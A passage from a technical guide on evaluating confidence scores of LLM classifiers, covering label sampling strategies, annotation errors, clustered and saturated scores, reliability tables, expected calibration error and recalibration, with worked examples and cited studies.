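The best division of labels therefore depends on which rate the team needs. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) describes Neyman allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. For the overall error rate in the example, this would put about 270 of the 600 labels in the low-scored group. A team that needs only the selective risk at 0.95 would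 put none there. In the paper's experiments with image classifiers, grouping by predicted accuracy cut the number of labels needed tenfold on one dataset and not at all on another. The experiments also showed that labelling the same share of every group was reliable and often better than random sampling.

Rare classes pose a similar problem. When a class makes up 1% of the inputs, a random sample of 500 contains about five examples. Teams often use keyword search to find more, but as *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) points out, any method other than random sampling gives a biased starting set. Items without the keyword can't be selected, so weighting the sample can't correct for their absence.

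A safer approach is to group items by the class the classifier gave them, then label most of those it assigned to the rare class and a random sample of the others. The sample matters because the cases the classifier missed are among those other items. Suppose the classifier flags 100 of 10,000 posts, and the team labels all 100 and a random 200 of the rest. Each missed post in the sample represents 49.5 posts, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimated number of missed posts a great deal. The estimate is unbiased but imprecise, and only labelling more of the unflagged posts can improve it.

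### Using confidence to choose what people label

A team can give each item its own probability of being labelled by a person, instead of forming groups. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025) base this probability on the confidence the classifier states in a second call. They train a small model on the human labels collected so far to predict the classifier's error from its confidence. Texts with a larger predicted error are more likely to go to a person.

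The estimate combines both kinds of label. In its simplest form, with *p* as the probability that a person labels the text, each text contributes:

- the model's label, if no person labelled it;
- the model's label + (human label − model's label) ÷ *p*, if a person did.

Suppose we want to estimate the share of polite texts, counting polite as 1 and not polite as 0, and the model wrongly labels a text as polite. If the probability *p* that a person checks the text is 0.2, then four times in five nobody checks it and it contributes 1. One time in five a person labels it 0, and it contributes 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.2 = −4. The average contribution is (4 × 1 − 4) ÷ 5 = 0, which matches the human label. This works for any *p* above zero, so the estimate stays valid even if the confidence scores are poor. The full method also gives the model's labels less weight when they don't help.

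The researchers tested the method with GPT-4o on five estimates about politeness, attitudes to global warming and political bias in news. With about 500 human labels, its estimates were as precise as those from 650 to 2,100 randomly chosen human labels. Its intervals were designed to contain the reference value 90% of the time, and did so in 91% to 97% of trials. Intervals based on GPT-4o's labels alone fell far short of that rate in four of the five cases. For global warming, they never contained the reference value, even though GPT-4o agreed with people most on that task. When the researchers added noise to the confidence scores, the method saved fewer human labels but its intervals remained valid.

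The method was designed for estimates such as the share of polite texts, and it needs care when used to estimate selective risk. It assigns most of the human labelling to low-confidence texts, which an escalation policy would send to a second stage anyway. If a high-scored text has only a 2% chance of being labelled by a human, a single error found there counts as 50 errors in the estimate. A team should set a minimum labelling probability for high-scored texts or sample them as a separate group.

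Evidence on such weights is mixed. Berrada and colleagues used a similar approach, with a second language model to choose the items, and typically cut the error of their estimates by 25% to 50% on text classification. Liu and colleagues adapted it to tasks where the model writes longer answers and found no advantage over random sampling. They blame the weights, which become very large when the second model wrongly treats an item as easy, and recommend sampling by group instead.

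### Doubtful labels

Mistakes in the human labels can look like mistakes by the classifier. In the invented example, if annotators mislabel 2% of the 1,400 accepted items, 28 labels will be wrong. Most of these would appear as high-confidence classifier errors, and the whole test finds only 58 errors. Fogliato and colleagues therefore argue that test data needs more careful annotation than training data.

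Labelling errors are the biggest problem where the model is most confident. Berrada and colleagues examined a sentiment benchmark on which their method had failed. They looked at 45 sentences where Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, gave the recorded label a probability below about 0.7%, and 75% turned out to be mislabelled. A team should recheck its high-confidence errors before counting them against the classifier. But rechecking only the apparent errors would make the estimated risk too low, because the team would never find wrong human labels that happen to match the classifier's. The reviewer should also check a random sample of accepted items where the label and the classifier agree, without knowing what the classifier chose.

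Some items have no clear right answer, and a team can't identify them with only one annotator. In the Khan Academy study, the three experts were unanimous on 1,887 decisions and split two to one on 213. A team with several annotators per item should report results separately for unanimous and split items, since an error on a unanimous item is much stronger evidence against the classifier.

Models and people tend to find the same texts difficult. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models and three human coders label them under identical rules. Agreement between models and people was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Clarifying a vague rule improved agreement both among the people and between people and models. The three coders were the researchers,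 so other annotators might agree less. Still, the result suggests labelling a small random sample by hand and fixing unclear rules before building the full test set. If the rules change later, the team has to update the prompt, rerun the classifier and review the affected labels.

A low confidence score may be right for an ambiguous item, even when the classifier's label matches the majority. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using ChaosNLI, which has 100 human votes for each item. They imagined a perfect classifier whose probabilities equal the vote shares. If 60 of 100 people choose a label, the classifier chooses it with a confidence of 0.60. Its accuracy against the majority label is 100%, but its confidence is much lower. Its expected calibration error was therefore 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary trained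 classifier.

With only three annotators, the majority label is uncertain. If 60% of qualified people would choose a label, a panel of three will choose the other label by majority 35% of the time. The panel will also be unanimous 28% of the time, so unanimity among three people doesn't prove that an item is clear. More annotators per item would help, and *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) recommends them based on simulations. Those simulations are about comparing models, however, so they don't show how to divide a fixed budget to estimate selective risk.

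### Dependent items

The usual formula for error bars treats each item as independent evidence. Posts from one user, or forms built on one template, aren't independent, because the classifier is likely to get them all right or all wrong. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that account for such groups, using real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times as large, so the test was only as informative as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was just 1.10, so a team can't apply the same correction to every test set.

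A block bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole groups:

1. Assign every item to a group, such as its user, source document or template.
2. Draw groups at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeping all the items in each.
3. Compute coverage and selective risk on the resulting set.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

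Suppose 40 of the 58 high-confidence errors in the invented example come from a single template. With many groups in the set, about 37% of the resamples will leave that template out, while others will include it two or three times. The wide range of results shows how much the estimate depends on one template. An ordinary bootstrap, which resamples items separately, would include about 40 errors from that template in nearly every resample and give far too narrow a range.

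The team should also keep each group within one of its three sets. Otherwise, it may tune the prompt on some items from a template and test it on near-copies of those items. Repeated runs on the same input also belong to one group, so ten runs used to measure sampling agreement still count as one item.

The block bootstrap needs a reasonable number of groups. Burleigh's 2,100 decisions came from 1,200 conversations, 900 of which supplied two decisions each. Resampling whole conversations would account for these pairs, but all the conversations concerned the same four maths problems. With so few problems, no resampling method can reliably estimate how the classifier would do on a new one.

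## Scores bunched on a few high values

The first check on a confidence score needs no labels, so a team can run it before paying anyone to annotate a test set. The team runs the classifier on at least a few hundred recent inputs and looks only at the scores. If nearly all the scores take one or two values, the team has hardly any thresholds to choose from and should look for a better score before going further.

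### A check that needs no labels

The team should draw a histogram with one bar for each distinct score. The usual histogram, with one bar for each range of scores, hides ties, because 200 items at exactly 0.95 look the same as 200 items spread between 0.90 and 1.00. A few numbers then summarise the picture. For the 2,000 items of the invented example, they are:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Distinct values | 6 |
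| Share of items on the commonest value (0.95) | 55% |
| Share of items on the highest value (0.99) | 15% |
| Share of items at 0.90 or higher | 87.5% |

The share of scores at the most common value matters most for routing, because it equals the largest jump in coverage between one threshold and the next. Here, coverage jumps from 15% to 70%.

The team's own code can also cause scores to bunch. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, found that 980 of 1,500 scores recorded for gpt-oss-120b were exactly 50, and that the parser had entered all of them as a default when it could not find a confidence in the answer. Rounding can also create ties. Token probabilities of 0.9962 and 0.9991 both become 1.00 if the code keeps two decimals, so the team should store the unrounded values.

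The check can rule a score out, but a score that passes isn't necessarily good. Random numbers would pass easily because every item would get a different value.

### Saturation and clustering

Saturation (scores crowded near the top of the scale) and clustering (many items tied on a few values) often occur together, but they cause different problems.

A score can be saturated without being clustered. If token probabilities run from 0.97 to 0.9999 and hardly any two are equal, a team can still accept any share of the items by choosing a threshold such as 0.9987. But familiar thresholds such as 0.90 or 0.95 accept everything, and the useful ones are so close together that a team can find them only by looking at the data.

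Scores can also be clustered without being saturated. If a quarter of the items score 0.2, a quarter 0.4, a quarter 0.6 and a quarter 0.8, the scores cover most of the scale, but the only possible coverages are 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A threshold of 0.65 accepts the same items as a threshold of 0.80 because no score lies between them.

When a score has both problems, a large group of items is tied at the top. The team can escalate the few items below that group, but to accept fewer items than the group contains, it has to escalate the whole group.

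Suppose the team in the invented example can review 1,000 of the 2,000 items and wants 50% coverage, which lies in the gap between 15% and 70%. A threshold of 0.95 escalates 600 items, leaving capacity for 400 more reviews, while a threshold of 0.99 escalates 1,700, which is 700 more than the team can review.

The same gap matters when the team sets an error limit. To keep selective risk at or below 3%, the team has to raise the threshold from 0.95, where the risk is 4.1%, to 0.99. This escalates another 1,100 items, which contain 55 errors, so reviewers check 20 items for each error they find, compared with about six among the 600 items below 0.95.

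### Eight values on a sentiment benchmark

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found such a gap with a real classifier. They had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, label film reviews from SST-2 as positive or negative and give a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each label. The model used only eight values on the whole test set: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of the scores were exactly 95.

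If a team escalated 23.6% of these reviews, the accepted labels would be 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, it would have to escalate 39.7%, because the next threshold up escalates another 140 reviews at once. Accuracy would then be 98.7%. A target above that would leave at most about 10% of reviews to accept, because over half of all scores are 95 and the only higher value is 98.

The size of this jump depends on the scores, but chance determined whether the team had to make it. Merdjanovska and colleagues used the 872 reviews of the standard test set, and 97.9% accuracy on the accepted reviews corresponds to about 14 errors. With 13 errors, accuracy would have been just above 98% and the team could have kept the lower threshold. When a score has few thresholds, one doubtful label can change the share of items the team escalates from a quarter to two fifths.

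The scores also clustered on SST-5, which has five grades of sentiment, on a set of shopping queries with four grades of relevance, and on questions from Yahoo! Answers with ten topics. Stated confidence took at most 12 distinct values on each of the four datasets. On average, the five most common values covered 92% of the items for Qwen3-32B and 96% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models reasoned first, these figures fell only slightly, to 89% and 90%.

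### Why the curve should be drawn in steps

Ties also distort comparisons between scores. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared methods by the accuracy–rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the accepted labels against the share of items rejected. It contains the same information as the risk–coverage curve, and the area under it summarises the curve in one number. That area depends on how we draw the curve between thresholds. Many researchers join the points with straight lines. The alternative is to draw steps, holding the accuracy at its current level until the next threshold.

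The choice reversed the ranking for Qwen3-32B, averaged over the four datasets:

| Score | Items on the five commonest values | Area with straight lines (rank) | Area with steps (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement, four runs | 100% | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
| Stated confidence | 92% | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Stated confidence, two best guesses | 93% | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Average of four stated confidences | 45% | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
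| Token probability | 0% | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

Sampling agreement fell from first place to last. Token probability, which has almost no ties, kept the same area. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no token probabilities available, sampling agreement again fell from first to last, this time out of four.

Drawing the curve in steps is correct because no threshold gives a rejection rate between those of two neighbouring scores. In the invented example, the team can reject 30% of the items and get an accuracy of 95.9%, or reject 85% and get 99.0%. A straight line between these points gives an accuracy of 97.4% at the midpoint, 57.5% rejection. But the team could reject 57.5% only by splitting the 1,100 tied items, and the scores give no basis for choosing among them. If it accepted a random half of them, it would expect 27.5 errors there and 3 among the items at 0.99, for a total of 30.5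 errors in 850 accepted items and an accuracy of 96.4%. The straight line therefore overstates the accuracy the team could expect from random selection by one percentage point.

The final stretch of the curve distorts the result even more. By convention, accuracy is 100% when everything is rejected, so a straight line rises to that point from the strictest real threshold. The more items share the highest score, the longer this line is and the more it inflates the area under the curve.

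The constant score of 0.922 is useless for routing, yet straight lines would give it an area of 0.961, almost as large as the 0.969 for the six-valued score in the example. With steps, the areas are 0.922 and 0.958. The same effect probably put sampling agreement first in the table, since it can take only a few values and the runs often all agree. Its 0.683 in the steps column is not much better than the 0.652 that the researchers got from random scores.

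They inspected the public code behind several earlier studies and found that it drew the curve with straight lines. A team should therefore check how a study drew its curve before relying on its ranking of confidence scores by this area.

### A validity screen for small open models

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) reports severe saturation in a preregistered study, meaning the researcher fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data. Cacioli gave 524 trivia questions to seven small models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families. The prompt asked only for an answer and then a confidence from 0 to 100.

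On average, 91.7% of the scores were 95 or higher. The share was above 87% for six of the seven models and 72.4% for the other. Two models had no scores below 50 in more than 500 answers.

Cacioli then applied a screen adapted from personality tests, which have scales for detecting people who give the same response to everything. The screen counts a score of 50 or more as high confidence and anything lower as low confidence. A model fails if any of the following holds:

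- it uses fewer than three distinct values, or more than 95% of its scores fall on the same side of 50;
- at least half of its right answers have low confidence;
- at least 95% of its wrong answers have high confidence;
- high confidence is more common among its wrong answers than among its right ones.

The last three rules need labelled answers. They also need a margin for sampling error, so that a model doesn't fail because of a few unlucky items. All seven models failed the first rule, which needs no labels.

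Even so, the AUROC of the stated confidence ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, which is above chance. Scores below the ceiling tended to go with wrong answers, but they were so rare that a team relying on the confidence scores would accept nearly everything.

A second prompt offered ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Models that had answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly now got less than 5% right in five of seven cases. The quoted wording includes an instruction to rate "the answer above" but none to answer the question, which may fully explain the drop. The result is therefore weak evidence against verbal scales.

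The single-author study covers only trivia questions, models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and one minimal numeric prompt. Cacioli limits the conclusion to these conditions and leaves open whether a more detailed prompt would do better.

The dividing line at 50 is a more serious weakness for anyone who wants to reuse the screen. The invented example would fail the first rule because all 2,000 scores are above 0.50, even though the error rate rises from 1% at the top of its scale to 50% at the bottom. Cacioli reached a similar conclusion in *Screen Before You Interpret*. The corrected version of November 2026 applies a revised screen to 33 models, each of which answered up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. With the line at 50, 24 of the 33 models failed, but 28 or 29 passed when the line was between 90 and 95, where the models divided their answers. The same version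 withdraws an earlier claim that the screen predicts how well a score will work for accepting and rejecting answers, because the test of that claim was circular.

Setting the threshold at each model's median score did not solve the problem, because so many scores were tied that the result depended on an arbitrary choice. When scores equal to the median counted as high, 31 of the 33 models passed, but 28 failed when those scores counted as low. Cacioli now recommends screening at the threshold the team intends to use. Passing at that threshold is only a minimum requirement. Gemma 3 12B passed at a threshold of 95 even though its AUROC was 0.505, barely above chance.

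### Larger and newer models

Saturation also occurs in larger models. In the MMLU data, the median model gave a score of 90 or more on 91% of the questions. Cacioli put a separate sample of 500 questions to 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the figure was 93%. Many of these scores still ranked answers usefully. The AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.84 on the smaller sample and averaged 0.70 on the larger one. A score can therefore be useful even when most of its values are near the ceiling, but most of its information lies in the small group of lower values.

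Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence score from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions. The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and the three most common values covered 78% to 92% of the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score was exactly 100 on 68.4% of the questions, and GPT-5.2's was 95 on 42.1%.

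The paper's performance figures need more caution than its counts. It reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the questions where it stated a confidence of 100 and on 78% of questions overall, with an AUROC of 0.79. These figures are inconsistent. If answers at 100 are hardly more accurate than the rest, wrong answers are nearly as likely as right ones to score 100, and the AUROC could not be much above 0.6 however well the other scores separated right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.2's accuracy of 78% on the school maths problems also looks low for such a model.

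The newest evidence shows large differences between models. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested AI agents on questions about changes in land use over four decades of satellite images, and recorded a confidence from 0 to 1 with each answer:

| Model | Runs with confidence of at least 0.9 | Accuracy in those runs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 84.9% | 0.67 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36.5% | 99.5% | 0.85 |
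| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.8% | 100% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 100% | 0.79 |

Gemini 3 Flash fits the familiar pattern, but the two Claude models almost never gave high confidence scores. A threshold of 0.9 would have accepted most of Gemini 3 Flash's answers and hardly any of the Claude models' answers, so a team that switches models can't reuse its threshold. The Claude scores may still be clustered, because the figures don't show how many answers share a value such as 0.7. The questions were also harder and more varied than those in most labelling tasks, and the same models may give higher scores on easier questions.

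### Why rescaling cannot help

As Sun and colleagues observed, rescaling adds no thresholds, because the 1,100 items tied at 0.95 would all get the same new score. Isotonic regression can even create ties, because it gives neighbouring scores the same value when the higher score has the lower observed accuracy.

Adding a little random noise to each score would break the ties, but only at random, so the accepted part of the tied group would still have an expected error rate of 5%. To do better, a team needs information that the original score left out. It can get this by changing the question it asks the model, recovering more detail from the model's answer, or adding a second signal.

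### Changing the question

Changing the scale helps only slightly at best, though it seems the easiest remedy to try. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 gave slightly more informative scores than one from 0 to 100 for every model they tested. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 was meant to make the models use the upper range more finely, but the scores crowded even closer to the top. A scale from 0 to 9 did not help Merdjanovska and colleagues either. On SST-2, Qwen3-32B used seven of the ten values but gave most reviews an 8 or 9.

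Changing the instructions can have a larger effect. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) asked ten commercial models whether texts were faithful to their sources. Hsiao compared an ordinary prompt with one that also warned the model that it had been overconfident in the past and asked it to argue for "true" and then for "false" before deciding. Hsiao measured how evenly the scores were spread across the scale, where 100% means that every part of the scale held the same share of items. With the added instructions, evenness rose from 67% to 81% for GPT-5.4 and from 53% to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

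The warning did most of the work. Asking for free-form reasoning instead of the two-sided argument undid some of its effect. Older models paid for the wider spread with accuracy, losing an average of 1.8 points, whereas the newer ones gained 0.7. (The study used balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight.)

A wider spread doesn't necessarily break ties, though. The measure counts how many scores fall in each range, so 200 items tied at 85 count the same as 200 different scores around 85. The study's six measures also don't include AUROC, so a team that tries this prompt should count the distinct values again and test whether items with lower scores are wrong more often.

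### Weighting digits by their probabilities

When a model writes "95", it has assigned probabilities to other digits as well, and the written number discards them. Merdjanovska and colleagues recover this information by replacing each digit with its average over all ten possibilities:

score = sum over *d* from 0 to 9 of 10 × *d* × P(tens digit = *d*) + sum over *d* from 0 to 9 of *d* × P(units digit = *d*)

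Suppose a model writes "95" for two items. For the first, the tens digit has a probability of 0.99 of being 9 and 0.01 of being 8, and the units digit has a probability of 0.9 of being 5 and 0.1 of being 8. The tens contribute 10 × (9 × 0.99 + 8 × 0.01) = 89.9 and the units 5 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.1 = 5.3, for a score of 95.2. For the second, the tens digit has a probability of 0.8 of being 9 and 0.2 of being 8, and the units digit has the same probabilities as before, for a score of 88 + 5.3 = 93.3. The two items are no longer tied, and the second ranks lower because the model gave a higher probability to a number in the eighties.

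On SST-2, this increased the number of distinct values from 8 to 630. A team could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the reviews instead of 39.7%. Averaged over the four datasets, the area under the stepped curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736. Averaging four stated confidences gave a slightly lower area, 0.734. The method needed no extra calls.

Most of the benefit comes from having more thresholds to choose from, because the ranking barely improved (AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670). The 28.1% is probably optimistic, because the threshold was chosen and tested on the same 872 reviews.

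The formula is approximate because the probabilities for the units digit depend on the tens digit the model wrote. If the model had started with 8, a different units digit might have been more likely. The researchers accept this error because the tens digit largely determines the score. The method also requires the model to write each digit as a separate token, and the formula covers only two-digit numbers. A team has to extend it to handle a score of 100 or ask the model for a number from 0 to 99.

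The main obstacle to digit weighting is access to token probabilities. According to Hsiao, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 provide them for the 20 most likely tokens, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 provide at most five, and only in some configurations. Gemini stopped offering them with version 3.0 Pro, and Claude never has. Digit weighting is therefore most practical with open-weight models.

### Averaging repeated scores

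If only the model's text output is available, a team can ask for the stated confidence several times at a temperature above zero and average the answers. If four runs give 95, 95, 90 and 95, the score is 93.75, a value the model is unlikely to write itself. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, averaging four runs cut the share of items on the five most common values from 92% to 45% for Qwen3-32B and from 96% to 42% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.678 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.691 to 0.705 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

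These gains are modest for the price. The averaged score cost about seven times as much as asking for the label alone, while a single stated confidence cost just under twice as much. Averaging also can't break ties between items that the model gives the same number every time.

Asking once for the two most likely labels, with a confidence for each, was cheaper than averaging and gave slightly higher AUROCs (0.689 and 0.710). But 93% to 95% of the items still had one of only five scores, so the method would help little if a team mainly needs more thresholds to choose from. It might be the better choice for a team whose current score ranks errors poorly.

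### Breaking ties with a second signal

A second signal, such as token probability, can rank items that have the same stated confidence. The team still sorts by stated confidence first, so the existing order is preserved, but it can now also set a threshold within the large group of tied items.

Suppose that the team in the invented example divides the 1,100 items at 0.95 by token probability, with this result:

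| Items scored 0.95 | Number | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher token probability | 700 | 14 | 2.0% |
| Lower token probability | 400 | 41 | 10.3% |

The team can now accept the 300 items at 0.99 and the 700 in the first row. Selective risk is 17 ÷ 1,000, or 1.7%, and coverage is 50%, up from the 15% the team had to settle for to stay under a 3% limit. The team escalates the other 1,000 items, which is as many as it can review.

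The second signal helps only if it differs from the first and is related to errors among the tied items. The first condition is often easy to meet. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* reports a rank correlation of only 0.086 between raw stated confidence and the signals from sampling and internal activations. Random noise would also have a low correlation with stated confidence, so checking the second condition requires labelled items from the tied group. If both halves of the group in the example had error rates near 5%, using the second signal would be no better than choosing items at random.

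If token probabilities are unavailable, the team can use sampling agreement as the second signal, and needs to run it only on the tied items. Five runs on each of the 1,100 tied items would take 5,500 calls, compared with 10,000 for the whole set. But most of the ties may remain. If all five runs agreed as often as they did in the grading study by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, about 985 of the 1,100 items would still have the same score.

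## Reading reliability tables and counts of high-confidence errors

Once a team has a labelled test set and a score with enough distinct values, it can make a reliability table, which lists how often the labels at each score are right. Many teams also count the wrong labels with high scores, since those errors won't be sent to a second stage. The table and the count are both simple to compute, but readers can easily misinterpret them.

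### Building the table

When a score takes only a few values, each value should have its own row. For the invented example, the table is:

| Score | Items | Wrong labels | Accuracy | 95% interval for accuracy | Gap between score and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 3 | 99.0% | 97.1% to 99.7% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1,100 | 55 | 95.0% | 93.5% to 96.1% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 350 | 35 | 90.0% | 86.4% to 92.7% | 0 |
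| 0.85 | 150 | 27 | 82.0% | 75.1% to 87.3% | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 70 | 21 | 70.0% | 58.5% to 79.5% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 15 | 50.0% | 33.2% to 66.8% | 0.10 |

The interval is the range of true accuracies compatible with the row's counts, and it matters most in rows with few items. Labels scored 0.60 were right half the time, but with only 30 items, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. That range includes 60%, so the test isn't enough to show that the score is overconfident.

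These are Wilson intervals, which most statistics packages compute. The formula in most textbooks, accuracy ± 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ items), works badly near 0% and 100%. For the top row it gives 97.9% to 100.1%, so the upper limit is impossible and the lower limit is too high. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the textbook formula is erratic for low error rates. When the true rate is 0.5%, its 95% interval contains that rate 94.5% of the time with 591 items, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. They recommend the Wilson interval or one close alternative for up to 40 items, and a simpler formula above that. The three give very similar results for larger samples, so a team can use the Wilson interval in every row.

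The expected calibration error (ECE) comes straight from the table:

ECE = sum over rows of (items in the row ÷ all items) × |score − accuracy|

Only two rows have a gap, so the ECE is (150 × 0.03 + 30 × 0.10) ÷ 2,000, or about 0.004. On this data, a score of 0.90 means a 90% chance that the label is correct. The scores are less good at ranking correct labels above wrong ones, with an AUROC of only about 0.73. Of the 156 errors, 55 have a score of exactly 0.95, as do 1,045 correct labels.

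### How the grouping affects the ECE

When a score such as token probability takes a different value for almost every item, the team has to group nearby values into bins. The usual chart, described in scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, plots each bin's observed frequency of positive cases against its average score. The number and placement of the bins can change the ECE considerably.

Wide bins hide gaps between confidence and accuracy that cancel each other out. Suppose the 58 errors at the top of the example were spread differently, with 18 among the 300 items at 0.99 and 40 among the 1,100 at 0.95. Labels scored 0.99 would then be right 94.0% of the time and those scored 0.95 would be right 96.4% of the time, so the higher score would mark the less reliable labels. A table with one row per score shows this fault, and the ECE rises from 0.004 to 0.019. With ten or fifteen bins of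 equal width, both scores fall in the top bin, the gaps cancel, and the ECE stays at 0.004. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that using 15 bins underestimates the ECE for some real combinations of model and dataset.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem. They hold few items, so their accuracies vary by chance. The ECE adds up absolute gaps, so these chance gaps accumulate instead of cancelling. If the six scores in the example were perfectly calibrated, a random sample of 2,000 items would still give an ECE of about 0.010 on average, and a sample of 200 would give about 0.03. The example's 0.004 is below the chance level only because its numbers are so tidy. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same effect in simulations of a perfectly calibrated image classifier. With 200 images and 15 bins, the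 ECE was consistently large even though the true calibration error was zero.

The number of bins can also change how close two scores appear in calibration. On the 842 questions in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037 with 15 bins, and a score computed from the model's internal activations had an ECE of 0.050. With 10 bins, the same scores and answers gave ECEs of 0.033 and 0.034, so the apparent advantage of stated confidence almost disappeared.

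Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of items gave more accurate estimates than bins of equal width. They also proposed adding bins as long as accuracy does not fall from any bin to the next. In ten tests on image classifiers, they checked whether each version of the ECE picked the same recalibration method as their best estimate of the true error. The usual version, with bins of equal width, did so in three tests and the new one in seven. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces bins with a second model trained to predict accuracy from the scores, though the result depends on how good that model is.

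Tied scores make it hard to form equal-sized bins, because the 1,100 items at 0.95 can't be separated by score. A team with clustered scores should keep one row per value, and a team with nearly continuous scores should use equal-sized bins. Either team can use simulation to estimate the ECE that chance alone would produce. It keeps the scores, marks each label as right with a probability equal to its score, computes the ECE, and repeats this a few thousand times. If the real ECE falls within the range of the simulated ones, the team has found no evidence of miscalibration.

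### What the table leaves out

A reliability table compares scores with accuracy row by row, so it doesn't show differences within a row. The 1,100 items at 0.95 might each have a 5% chance of being wrong, or they might include 1,000 easy items and 100 that are wrong half the time. The row would show about 95% accuracy in both cases. Averaging can also hide a rare class with a high error rate. If 20 of the 1,100 items belonged to such a class and 10 of them were wrong, the row could still show about 95% accuracy.

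The accuracies also depend on the mix of inputs tested. If next month's traffic contains more hard items, labels scored 0.95 may be right only 90% of the time, even though the classifier and its scoring method haven't changed.

A classifier can be well calibrated and still produce few labels that a team can accept. On the 842 questions in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, calibrated stated confidence never exceeded 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, so a team that needed 90% accuracy would have found almost nothing to accept.

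The reliability table measures only the classifier's accuracy, so it can't show whether a reviewer would correctly classify more than half of the items scored 0.60.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and outcome, doesn't fill these gaps. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, so a model with a lower Brier score may be worse calibrated but better at discriminating, according to the scikit-learn documentation. It also depends heavily on accuracy. In the example, the classifier's confidence scores get 0.066, and the constant score of 0.922, which is useless for routing, gets 0.072. Both are low because the classifier is usually right. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of how models state confidence before and after reasoning, reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score.

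### Recalibration

If the table shows that scores are too high or too low, a team can recalibrate them by fitting a rule that converts each raw score into a better estimate of accuracy. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) names Platt scaling and isotonic regression as the two most popular methods and describes temperature scaling as a simpler variant of Platt scaling.

Temperature and Platt scaling first convert the score *s* to log-odds, *z* = ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)). They then apply:

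- temperature scaling: new score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*))
- Platt scaling: new score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*a* × *z* + *b*)))

The team chooses *T*, or *a* and *b*, to fit labelled data. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.90 becomes 0.75. (A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the code has to cap it first.)

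Both rules are strictly increasing when *T* and *a* are positive, so they never reverse the order of two scores or make different scores equal. Like subtracting 0.30 from every score, they leave the AUROC and the risk–coverage curve unchanged.

In an extreme case, Luo and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the stated confidence of the model they had trained only to give correct answers, using questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. The best temperature was about 47.9, which compressed stated values between 0.5 and 1.0 into a range from 0.50 to 0.62. Readers of the new scores would no longer mistake the model's answers for near certainties, but the risk–coverage curve did not change.

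*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models used as content moderators, found that all of its general-purpose models were substantially overconfident. The best temperatures for rescaling their scores ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, but rescaling did not change their risk–coverage curves. The benefit of escalating each model's least confident items depended on how well its confidence score ranked errors below correct answers, not on its overall accuracy or ECE.

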